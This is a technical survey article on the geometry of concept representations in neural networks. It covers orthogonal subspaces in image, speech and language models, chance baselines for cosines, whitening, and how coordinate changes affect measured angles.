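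They report this correlation only for *R*², not for the cosine alone, so the survey provides no evidence that models with more nearly orthogonal concepts generalise better. It may not have been possible to find a correlation with the cosine, because the pretrained models' mean cosines all fall between about 0.09 and 0.12, which leaves little variation to compare with accuracy.

The correlation between *R*² and accuracy is also partly built into the method. *R*² is computed in a space defined by the probes' directions, and accuracy is measured with the same kind of probe. When concepts are easy to find, the probes find better directions, which can raise both numbers. *R*² rose when the probes had more combinations to learn from, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The correlation may also reflect general quality, since a better model may be both more additive and more accurate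 without one causing the other.

Using text in place of the trained probes removes the need for training but not this dependence. For models with a text encoder, the representation of a phrase such as "A picture of a small object" can serve as a probe. With these probes, *R*² and accuracy again rose together for the rendered animals and for ImageNet-AO. Both datasets appeared after the original CLIP models and contain many odd combinations that are unlikely to be in those models' training data. In the main survey, by contrast, a held-out combination was absent from the probe's training data but may have been in the encoder's.

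Additivity and accuracy are much less closely linked for single images. Uselis and colleagues looked at the ImageNet-AO images that a SigLIP 2 model represented most and least additively. The model misclassified some of the most additive images and correctly classified some of the least additive. Additivity may help rank models but not predict which images a model will misclassify.

### Concepts in an image generator

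All these models turn images into vectors, while text-to-image models do the reverse. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) asked whether concepts also have their own subspaces in text-to-image models. They used Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image that fits the prompt remains.

At each step, the network estimates the *score*, the direction in which to change the current image *y* to make it more probable given the prompt:

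**s**(*y*) = ∇ log *p*(*y* | prompt)

Wang and colleagues treat the score as the representation of the prompt. This choice makes additivity a consequence of probability theory. Suppose an image consists of one part that depends only on the style, another that depends only on the subject, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the image is then a product of three terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

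**s** = **s**(style) + **s**(subject) + **s**(remainder)

*Causal separability* is the condition that the visual features of one concept can be generated without using the value of the other, and that the parts can then be combined into the full image. If it holds, each concept has a subspace, and a concept with *L* values needs at most *L* − 1 dimensions at any given *y*.

To find the subspace for sex, they subtract the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman". If *P* is the projection onto this subspace, they edit an image by using

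**s**(edited) = (*I* − *P*) **s**(original prompt) + *P* **s**(new prompt)

at every step. This replaces the part of the score that lies in the concept's subspace and keeps the rest.

The proof shows that the scores add, but not that the subspaces are perpendicular. They are perpendicular if the two concepts affect different pixels, but in general they can be at any angle. If they aren't perpendicular, the projection also picks up part of the other concept from the new prompt. That part should be small when the new prompt keeps the subject, as in "a portrait of a mathematician, in Fauvism style". It can be larger when the new prompt is just "a person", which Wang and colleagues used to get portraits of both male and female mathematicians instead of almost only men.

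They tested concept algebra on 49 unlikely pairings of style and content, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results with those of direct prompting and of concept composition, which adds the style's score without projecting it onto a subspace. They preferred concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, concept composition in 16.4% and direct prompting in 16.2%, and rejected all three in the remaining 19.8%. The advantage over concept composition suggests that confining the change to a subspace helps. However, in the paper's procedure for style edits, the original prompt alone guides the first 20% of the steps to preserve the content, and this may also have contributed.

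### When a concept has no subspace of its own

Causal separability fails for some ordinary pairs of concepts. Wang and colleagues give the example of species and sex. A male deer has antlers and a man does not, so no part of an image shows "male" independently of the species. They computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and used it to try to turn a portrait of a nurse into one of a male nurse. The nurse's sex did not change, although the same kind of edit had worked with a direction computed from "a man" and "a woman".

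This is a single demonstration, but it shows a general limit of concept vectors. With a balanced set of deer and humans, one could average all the males, subtract the overall mean and get a vector for "male". That vector would blend antlers with male human features and describe males of neither species well. Its cosine with the vector for "deer" could still be near zero, and a probe trained on both species could still predict sex accurately. *R*² would be lower, because the effect of sex on the representation depends on the species.

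The grids in the survey contain few pairs like this. A flat heart can be any colour at any position without changing how its other properties look, so the images are close to separable. The low cosines therefore come from concepts that are unusually easy to separate. Stein and colleagues note a similar limit for language, where the meanings of "hot" and "dog" do not combine into the meaning of "hot dog".

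## Measurements on pretrained language and speech models

Recorded speech comes close to a complete grid of concept combinations without any rendering, because each speaker uses nearly every phone (a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat") within a few minutes. The speaker's identity also has little influence on which phones occur. Written text is less convenient because a sentence's grammar and meaning constrain each other, and nobody can list all the values of "meaning".

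### Speakers and phones

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied three networks trained on unlabelled English recordings. Each network computes one vector for every 10-millisecond frame of sound and learns by predicting later frames. CPC-big and CPC-small learn to pick the true future frame from a set of decoys, while APC predicts the frame directly.

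To find the speaker subspace, Liu and colleagues averaged all the frames from each of 40 speakers and took the principal components of the 40 averages, in order of variance. They found the phone subspace in the same way, using the averages for 39 phones.

For each of the top 20 speaker directions in CPC-big, Liu and colleagues found the closest phone direction. The absolute cosines between these pairs averaged 0.13, and the largest was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Taking the closest match is a stricter test than averaging over all pairs. In CPC-big's 512 dimensions, the closest of a few dozen random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.1.

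Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for each of the 1,560 combinations of speaker and phone and analysed those averages together. Of the top 13 directions, ten matched only phone directions and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both, separating male from female voices while also varying with the phone. The two concepts could still have separate directions, because when two perpendicular directions have similar variance, principal components analysis can return any rotated pair in their plane, and each direction in a rotated pair mixes the original two. They report a cosine of only 0.169 between the speaker and phone directions involved.

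Liu and colleagues tested whether removing speaker information harms phone recognition by subtracting each frame's components along all 40 speaker directions and training new linear probes. They also ran a discrimination test, which needs no training and checks whether a recording of "aba" is closer to another "aba" than to an "apa" by a different speaker. The table gives error rates before and after the removal.

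| Network | Speaker probe | Phone probe | Discrimination across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 0.5% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 4.1% → 3.8% |
| CPC-small | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 8.1% → 6.7% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 9.8% → 9.2% |

Removing speaker information lowered phone recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point. Discrimination improved because it depends on distances, which no longer included most of the difference between voices. Some speaker information remained, since the probes could still identify the speaker for about 15–18% of frames, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

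The speaker directions transfer only partly to new voices. When Liu and colleagues estimated them from 251 other speakers, the speaker probe's error on CPC-big rose to only 65.5%, instead of 82.3%. Discrimination still improved for a third group of speakers. In CPC-small, for example, the error fell from 7.5% to 6.4%. For APC, subtracting each recording's own average worked slightly better, and it requires no speaker subspace.

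### Cumulative Residual Variance

Like principal angles, a table of cosines ignores how much variance each direction carries. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, introduced a measure that takes this into account, *Cumulative Residual Variance* (CRV). To measure how much of the phone variance survives the removal of speaker directions, one proceeds as follows:

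1. Compute the phone averages and the speaker averages, and find the principal directions of the speaker averages.
2. Remove the first speaker direction from the phone averages and record the share of their variance that is left.
3. Remove the second speaker direction as well, then the third, and so on, recording the share each time.
4. Plot these shares against the share of speaker variance removed so far, and take the area under the curve.

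If *s*ₖ is the share of speaker variance along direction *k*, and *r*ₖ is the share of phone variance left after removing the first *k* directions, the area is

CRV = Σₖ *s*ₖ*r*ₖ.

A value of 1 means that the two subspaces are orthogonal. For a small example, take a space with three perpendicular axes. The speaker averages have 80% of their variance along axis 1 and 20% along axis 2. The phone averages share one of these axes and also use axis 3:

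| Phone variance | Left after removing axis 1 | Left after removing axes 1 and 2 | CRV | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on axis 1, 10% on axis 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10% on axis 1, 90% on axis 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 90% on axis 2, 10% on axis 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 10% on axis 2, 90% on axis 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The mean cosine is the same in every row because one of the four pairs of directions is parallel and the others are perpendicular. CRV distinguishes a serious overlap from a trivial one, but it can still mislead. In the third row, the score is 0.82, yet removing the whole speaker subspace would destroy 90% of the phone variance. For concept erasure, the end of the curve therefore matters as well as the area under it.

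CRV also depends on which concept one removes. In the first row, removing the phone directions from the speaker averages gives 0.20 instead of 0.10.

Mohamed and colleagues applied the measure to CPC-big and five transformers (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, WavLM+ and data2vec). All six had largely orthogonal phone and speaker subspaces, but in an untrained CPC network the first two speaker directions nearly coincided with the first two phone directions. An untrained HuBERT scored fairly high in its last layers, though below the trained models, so some of the separation in transformers may come from the architecture.

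Layers with higher CRV also tended to have more accurate phone probes. The rank correlation was between 0.54 and 0.78 within each transformer. It was 1.0 for CPC-big, but that network has only four recurrent layers. Neighbouring layers are also very similar, so these correlations rest on less independent evidence than the number of layers suggests.

How evenly the phone averages spread over their subspace predicted phone accuracy better. Removing the phone directions from the phone averages themselves gives a score for this evenness, which is 0 if the averages all lie on one line and approaches 0.5 if they use many directions equally. The score correlated with phone accuracy at 0.69 to 0.90 within each trained model and at 0.94 over all the networks together. For recognising phones, an even spread seems to matter more than being perpendicular to speakers.

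The corresponding link for speakers was weak. No single model showed a significant correlation between speaker accuracy and the share of speaker variance that remains after removing phone information. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, speaker probes were less accurate than on untrained networks. A network can thus keep two subspaces separate while losing much of the information in one of them.

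### Other languages, and tones

All these networks were trained on English. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) compares wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, testing each on those four languages and Thai. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, a syllable's pitch pattern, or *tone*, distinguishes one word from another, so the researchers could measure tone as a third concept.

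Phone and tone probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where models trained on the test language had an advantage, though usually a small one. Speaker probes were most accurate in the early layers, around the second to fourth of twelve, and did not benefit from a matching language. Phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal for every pairing of training and test language, with no clear pattern across pairings.

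Tones were somewhat less separate from both speakers and phones. The CRV for tones after removing phones was highest in Mandarin, lower in Vietnamese and lowest in Thai. Gubian and colleagues suspected that this reflects how strongly tones and phones depend on each other in each language, so they measured the dependence on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1. For syllable-final consonants, it was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. The order was the same for vowels and initial consonants. Three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Gubian and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that networks represent statistically independent concepts in orthogonal subspaces, but they call the evidence far from conclusive.

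A simpler explanation involves only the averages. Suppose tone and phone have two values each, and a network represents them by perpendicular steps **a** and **b** of equal length. If tone and phone match in 55% of syllables instead of 50%, the average for one tone is **a** + 0.1**b**, because it includes slightly more of the matching phone. The average for that phone is **b** + 0.1**a**. The cosine between these averages is about 0.2, although the network's own steps are perpendicular. An uneven test language would therefore lower the measured orthogonality in any model, which fits the finding that the test language mattered more than the training language. Repeating the measurement on syllables in which every tone occurs equally often with every phone would distinguish the two explanations.

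Naowarat and colleagues have since re-examined the phone and speaker subspaces, and their results are relevant to the comparison of estimation methods. The vector for one frame also carries information about the phones before and after it. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that previous, current and next phones occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, which would let the model represent their order.

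### Grammar and meaning

In an early study of text, *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) examined whether BERT, a language model from 2018, represents grammar separately from word meaning. They described each as a tree. The grammar tree places a word under the word it depends on. The meaning tree comes from the dictionary database WordNet and places a word under a more general term, such as "dog" under "animal".

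Their probe first rotates BERT's 1,024-dimensional space, using the same rotation *V* for every task, and then multiplies each new coordinate by a weight that belongs to one task. It learns both so that the squared distance between two words,

‖**s** ⊙ *V*ᵀ(**h** − **h**′)‖²,

matches the number of steps between them in the tree. Here **h** and **h**′ are the representations of the two words, **s** is the list of weights for the task, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Most weights shrank to zero during training, and the coordinates that kept a weight show which part of the space a task uses.

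In layer 16 of 24, grammatical distance used 126 coordinates and distance in meaning used 131, with none in common. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 16. The two sets also had no overlap in layer 6, overlapped a little in the first layer, and shared most of their coordinates in the last. Word order overlapped more with grammar, probably because a word often depends on one close to it. Of the 70 coordinates used for distance in word order, 23 were also used for grammatical distance, compared with about nine expected by chance.

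The coordinates are perpendicular by design, so the study could not have found two subspaces at another angle, such as 60 degrees. It did find that perpendicular sets of coordinates are enough to read both the grammar and meaning trees well. With all tasks trained together, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached 0.83 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning in the best layers, compared with 0.21 for randomly generated trees.

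In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short sentences. For a sentence's grammar vector, they averaged the representations of other sentences with the same sequence of word classes, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". For its meaning vector, they averaged the representations of its translations into six languages. They then removed one of these directions from each sentence's representation, used a linear probe to predict the sequence of word classes, and checked whether the sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosine similarity to it.

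| Direction removed | Grammar probe accuracy | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sentence type's grammar | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The separation looks clean in these results, which are the best over all layers. Removing grammar even helped to find paraphrases, which by design have different grammar. When Acevedo and colleagues also compared sentences by whether they have the same nearest neighbours, the separation was one-sided. Removing meaning left grammatical similarity largely intact, but removing grammar clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, most of all in the middle layers. One explanation they offer is that grammar carries part of the meaning, such as which noun comes before the verb.

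Removal also left some information about meaning, since the right paraphrase still ranked in the top three 66% of the time. Together, the two vectors accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's representation in the middle layers.

### Probe weights and concept vectors

Several recent studies of language models report the cosine between the weight vectors of two linear probes rather than between two concept vectors. The two cosines can be very different. In the earlier example with a colour step of (1, 0) and a shape step of (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the steps is 0.6. The colour probe that ignores shape has weights proportional to (0.8, −0.6), and the shape probe that ignores colour has weights proportional to (0, 1). The cosine between these weights is −0.6, because each probe's weights must be perpendicular to the other concept's step and the two steps point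 partly in the same direction.

In general, a linear probe fitted by least squares with a penalty λ on the squared length of its weights (*ridge regression*) has the weights

**w** = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹**d**,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and **d** is their covariance with the label. For a concept with two values, **d** points along the difference vector. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the directions in which the representations vary most, so that weight vectors emphasise quieter directions. Two concepts can then have nearly perpendicular weights and clearly slanted difference vectors, or the reverse.

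Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes and a test of orthogonality to study two concepts in models from three families, with seven or eight billion parameters. The concepts are how often a model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts and the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, ridge probes predicted up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the two signals are orthogonal.

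In the same model, the difference vector from low to high confidence had a cosine of up to 0.26 with the vector from low to high accuracy when the model only rated its confidence. The cosine fell to −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response. Both figures come from the same method, so the change is an effect of the prompt. The gap between either figure and the probes' cosine of 0.04 could come from the method, the prompts or both. Each pair of difference vectors came from a single type of prompt, whereas the accuracy probe was trained on prompts that only asked for a solution and the confidence probe on prompts that only asked for a rating.

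Because one weight vector per concept might miss something, Miao and Ungar fitted ten perpendicular directions for each concept in a space reduced to 200 dimensions. The mean principal angle between the two subspaces was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random subspaces. The smallest angle in any layer was about 57 degrees, somewhat below the roughly 65 degrees expected by chance. After the accuracy directions were removed, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the confidence directions had a larger effect in some layers, where the accuracy probe kept only 72%.

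Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated readings. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) notes that projections onto nearly orthogonal subspaces can remain correlated when representations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, suppose one probe reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation and another reads the second. If the variance is 9 along the diagonal between the two axes and 1 perpendicular to it, the two readings have a correlation of 0.8.

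*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared linear probes with a classifier based on the cosine between a representation and its nearest examples. Both had to recognise which of 30 personas a model was using. Each score is the probability of ranking an example of the right persona above an example of another, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 0.97 in a Llama model, 0.73 in Qwen and 0.80 in Mistral, while the cosine classifier scored about 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Projecting the representations onto ten directions taken from the probes closed more than half of the gap between the two methods in each model. Most of the cosine between two whole representations comes from directions unrelated to the persona.

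### When related concepts share directions

Some concepts should not be orthogonal. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (later retitled *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs*), Lei and Cooper (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B about the first 50 chemical elements. They trained linear probes for attributes such as atomic number, atomic mass, group (the column of the periodic table) and period (the row), then computed cosines between the probes' weights in each of the model's 80 layers.

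The cosines were high in the first layers, where the wording of the prompts dominates, then fell, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. For comparison, 99.9% of random pairs in a space with this many dimensions have cosines within ±0.036. Lei and Cooper interpret the pattern as related facts overlapping in the middle layers and being separated for output in the later ones. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, a workshop paper on the same research, also describes the attributes in the middle layers as overlapping.

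Some overlap is unavoidable because atomic mass rises almost in step with atomic number. A probe for one is nearly a probe for the other, and no experiment with real elements can vary the two separately. The fall in the cosines in the last layers could also have more than one cause. Lei and Cooper predicted an element's group from prompts that asked only for its atomic number. This worked about as well as using prompts about the group up to the middle layers, but much less well in later ones. The last layers may therefore be dropping facts that the answer does not need. Each probe was also trained on prompts about its own attribute. These prompts call for different answers, which could by itself make the probes' weights less similar near the output.

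In other Llama models too, the overlap between subspaces depends on which concepts are compared. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) computed the projection overlap between the subspaces for several domains of meaning in Llama 3 8B. Most were largely disjoint, but the subspaces for spatial relations and for order in a sequence overlapped, perhaps because both arrange things along a line.

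*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, and found that the overlap between subspaces changed with the layer. The model has to combine a starting point with an offset, such as a number of months to add. Just before layer 18, which performs the main computation, the subspaces for these two inputs overlapped well above chance. The subspaces that hold the answers to different tasks also became more similar around layers 16 to 20. Shared directions for the answers would be useful if the model solves all these tasks by the same addition, because later layers could then read every answer in the same way.

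## Comparisons with chance, untrained networks and other inner products

A low cosine between two vectors means little until it is compared with the cosine between unrelated vectors, which can be even closer to zero than 0.1. The cosine also depends on the coordinates used to measure it, and a network's predictions do not determine those coordinates. Probe accuracy needs comparisons too, because a linear classifier with enough dimensions can fit meaningless labels.

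### The cosine of two random directions

Choose two directions at random in a space of *d* dimensions. Rotating the space leaves the angle between them unchanged, so suppose that the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector, a random vector of length 1. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, which must be 1/*d*. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

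1/√*d*.

In 768 dimensions, a common size, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used this figure in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* to study search systems that rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. They compared the direction from human-written to machine-written passages with the direction from irrelevant to relevant ones. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.108 on most of their datasets, whereas about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.108 (three standard deviations).

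Comparison with chance is useful there because Huang and colleagues were looking for a high cosine. A claim of orthogonality is harder to support because random directions are already almost orthogonal. For example, a cosine of 0.02 in 768 dimensions is no evidence that training has separated two concepts.

Studies that average absolute cosines need a slightly different chance baseline, because positive and negative values no longer cancel. The mean absolute cosine between random directions in *d* dimensions is about 0.8/√*d*, or 0.029 when *d* is 768.

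### Effective dimension

This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. As mentioned earlier, a few dominant directions can make chance cosines larger.

To see how much larger, let two vectors be independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Their squared dot product averages tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the squared length of each vector averages tr Σ. The squared cosine is therefore about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² on average. With equal variance in every direction this is 1/*d*, so in general the *effective dimension*

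*d*ₑ = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

takes the place of *d*. It can be far below the number of coordinates. In a 768-dimensional space, a single direction with 14% of the total variance reduces it to about 50, even if the other 767 directions share the rest equally.

The table gives chance values for vectors spread evenly over different numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Mean absolute cosine |
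|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

In the 2026 survey by Uselis and colleagues, the mean absolute cosine between concepts was about 0.1 for pretrained image models and 0.32 for an untrained one. In a 768-dimensional space with evenly spread variance, 0.1 would be more than three times the chance value, so the concepts would be less orthogonal than random directions. If the effective dimension were 50, 0.1 would be close to the chance value.

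The untrained network's cosine of 0.32 is what random directions would give in six or seven dimensions. Training may have lowered the cosine by moving the concepts apart, or merely by spreading the representations from about six directions to about 60. The comparison with an untrained network does not distinguish these explanations, because training changes both at once.

A researcher can test whether a low cosine is specific to the concepts or follows from the network's overall geometry by shuffling the concept labels among the images and recomputing the cosines for the same network. The shuffled averages carry no information about the concepts, but they have the same dominant directions as the network's representations. If a trained model's cosine is 0.1 with the real labels and 0.3 with shuffled ones, its concept directions are closer to orthogonal than the overall geometry requires. If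 both values are 0.1, the overall geometry is enough to explain the low cosine.

Huang and colleagues used a similar control because the vectors in their search systems are unevenly spread. They computed the difference between the vectors for each human-written passage and its machine-written counterpart. They then randomly reversed the signs of these differences 1,000 times, which keeps their lengths and the geometry of the space but removes any consistent direction. None of the 1,000 runs matched the original alignment.

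### The causal inner product

In language models, the choice of coordinates has caused a dispute about whether measured orthogonality reflects meaning at all. The dispute concerns the last step of the model, which turns a vector λ for the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Each token *y* in the vocabulary has a vector γ(*y*), its *unembedding*, and its probability is proportional to

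exp(λ · γ(*y*)).

One can subtract a fixed vector from all the unembeddings, multiply the results by any invertible matrix *A*, and multiply λ by the transposed inverse of *A*. Every token's score then changes by the same amount, which cancels when the model computes probabilities, so the angles between the unembeddings can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) ask which coordinates suit the meaning of words. They build on an earlier proposal, the *causal inner product*. This way of computing dot products makes two concepts orthogonal if each can change without the other. For example, a text can switch from French to English without changing the sex of the person it describes. In practice, they whiten the unembeddings using the covariance over the whole vocabulary,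 then compute ordinary cosines.

They extend the idea to pairs of concepts in which one contains the other. Making the next word more likely to be an animal should not make it more likely to be a mammal rather than a bird. A vector for "animal" that meets this condition must be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal", and also to "mammal" minus "animal", the part of "mammal" that goes beyond being an animal.

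Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. For each category, they estimated the direction that best separates its words from the rest of the vocabulary while giving those words similar scores. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as the theory predicts.

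### Made-up categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The critics ran Park and colleagues' code on a list of emotion words and found that "joy" was similarly orthogonal to "sadness", although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They then made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. These categories produced similar results, and so did animal categories when the critics replaced the trained unembeddings with random numbers.

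A short calculation shows why. Suppose all the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, which whitening nearly achieves if the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Choose any *m* tokens as a parent category and any *k* of those as a child, and let **p** and **c** be the averages of their vectors. The dot product of **p** with itself is 1/*m*. The dot product of **p** with **c** is also 1/*m*, because each of the *k* shared tokens contributes 1/(*mk*). Therefore

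**p** · (**c** − **p**) = 0

whatever the tokens mean. The result depends only on the child being a subset of the parent.

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. The critics argue that orthogonality should still hold approximately, with errors of about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. A test therefore supports the theory only if a nonsense hierarchy would fail it.

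### What the shuffled controls add

The February 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes several controls, though it does not cite the critics. One control replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the original result is not merely a by-product of high dimension.

This control is weaker than it looks. For a wrong parent **r** and a child **c**, it uses the cosine between **r** and **c** − **r**. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so if **r** and **c** have equal lengths, this cosine is about −0.71 because **c** − **r** contains −**r**. Chance alone would therefore produce the contrast with the true parent, which shares words with its child.

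In a second control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that a word's vector was unrelated to its meaning. The orthogonality remained, as the calculation above predicts. They then estimated every category from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real unembeddings but was around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

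The same calculation explains this value. With 70% samples, the dot product of **p** with **c** is still 1/*m* on average, but that of **p** with itself rises to 1/(0.7*m*). The cosine between **p** and **c** − **p** is then −0.24 for a child with half of the parent's words and −0.16 for a child with a quarter of them. The cosine is negative because the parent's sampling error appears in **p** and, with its sign reversed, in **c** − **p**. Real animal words have a shared component that is much larger than this error, so their cosine stays near 0.

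The control thus shows that words in a real category have something in common. It is less direct evidence for right angles, because the estimation method already searches for a direction along which all the words in a category score the same.

Held-out words give better evidence of a shared component. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the real unembeddings and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. A nonsense category, such as a random list of objects, should fail this test because its members have no common feature.

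Related categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also had clearly positive cosines, as expected if both contain the vector for "animal". These cosines fell to nearly 0 after shuffling, so they are better evidence about meaning here than the cosines of zero.

Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal direction to the model's final vector. On average, the score of animal words relative to plant words rose by 5.1, while the score of reptile words relative to mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for individual pairs was 1.2, and a change of that size shifts the odds between two words about threefold. The change in score is by definition the dot product between the added vector and the difference between two unembeddings, so this test is not an independent check of the geometry either.

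*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers another explanation for the hierarchy, deriving it from how often words appear near one another. In word vectors built from these counts, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. The same pattern appears in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

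The whitening step also limits the method to the model's last layer, because that layer has a set of token vectors to whiten. Park and colleagues leave open how to measure angles in earlier layers, where most of the studies in the previous section took their measurements.

### The same probe accuracy at any angle

The freedom to change coordinates is not peculiar to the last layer of a language model. Let *M* be any invertible matrix, and replace each representation **z** by *M***z**. If a linear probe has weights **w** and constant *t*, a new probe with weights (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ**w** and the same constant gives

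((*M*⁻¹)ᵀ**w**) · (*M***z**) + *t* = **w** · **z** + *t*.

Every input gets the same score as before. A straight boundary can separate the red objects from the blue ones after the change if and only if one could before.

A linear map can change the angles between concepts almost arbitrarily. In the toy network from the first section, red is at (1, 0) and square is at (0, 1). A matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.436) raises the cosine between red and square from 0 to 0.9.

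| Combination | Before | After | Colour score after | Shape score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.436) | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.436) | 1 | −1 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.436) | −1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1.9, −0.436) | −1 | −1 |

The new colour score is the first coordinate minus 2.06 times the second, and the new shape score is 2.29 times the second. Both concepts remain perfectly readable. Conversely, a suitable matrix can make any set of concept steps perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

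Whitening does this automatically in simple cases. Let **a** and **b** be the steps for two concepts with two values each, on balanced data with no other variation, and let *B* be the matrix with **a** and **b** as its columns. The covariance matrix is *BB*ᵀ. After whitening, the dot products between the steps are the entries of *B*ᵀ(*BB*ᵀ)⁻¹*B*, which is the identity matrix, so the steps become perpendicular whether their original cosine was 0.1 or 0.9. If the two concepts are correlated in the data, the cosine between their whitened averages equals that correlation, so a whitened cosine can depend more on the dataset than on the network.

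Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a hidden layer's output in trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the following classifier to compensate, so that every prediction stayed the same. On small images of handwritten digits, the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. On small photographs, the cosine changed by 0.05 on average. With a stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the photographs got a different nearest neighbour.

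Cain recommends either using measures that no invertible map can change, or choosing one set of coordinates, such as whitened ones, and reporting it. The experiments measured cosines between individual images rather than concept vectors, but the algebra is the same for both.

To make a claim about concepts, one has to decide which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on this point. If only rotations count, "red and square are perpendicular" is a claim about the network. If every invertible linear map counts, that sentence has no fixed truth value, though "a linear probe can read both" still has one.

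### When training fixes the angle

Training may be more likely to produce one set of coordinates than another, even when both give the same predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when training could equally well produce either set for a simple recommendation model. The model gives each user and each item, such as a film, a vector, and predicts the user's interest from their dot product. Doubling a coordinate in every user vector and halving the same coordinate in every item vector leaves the predictions unchanged.

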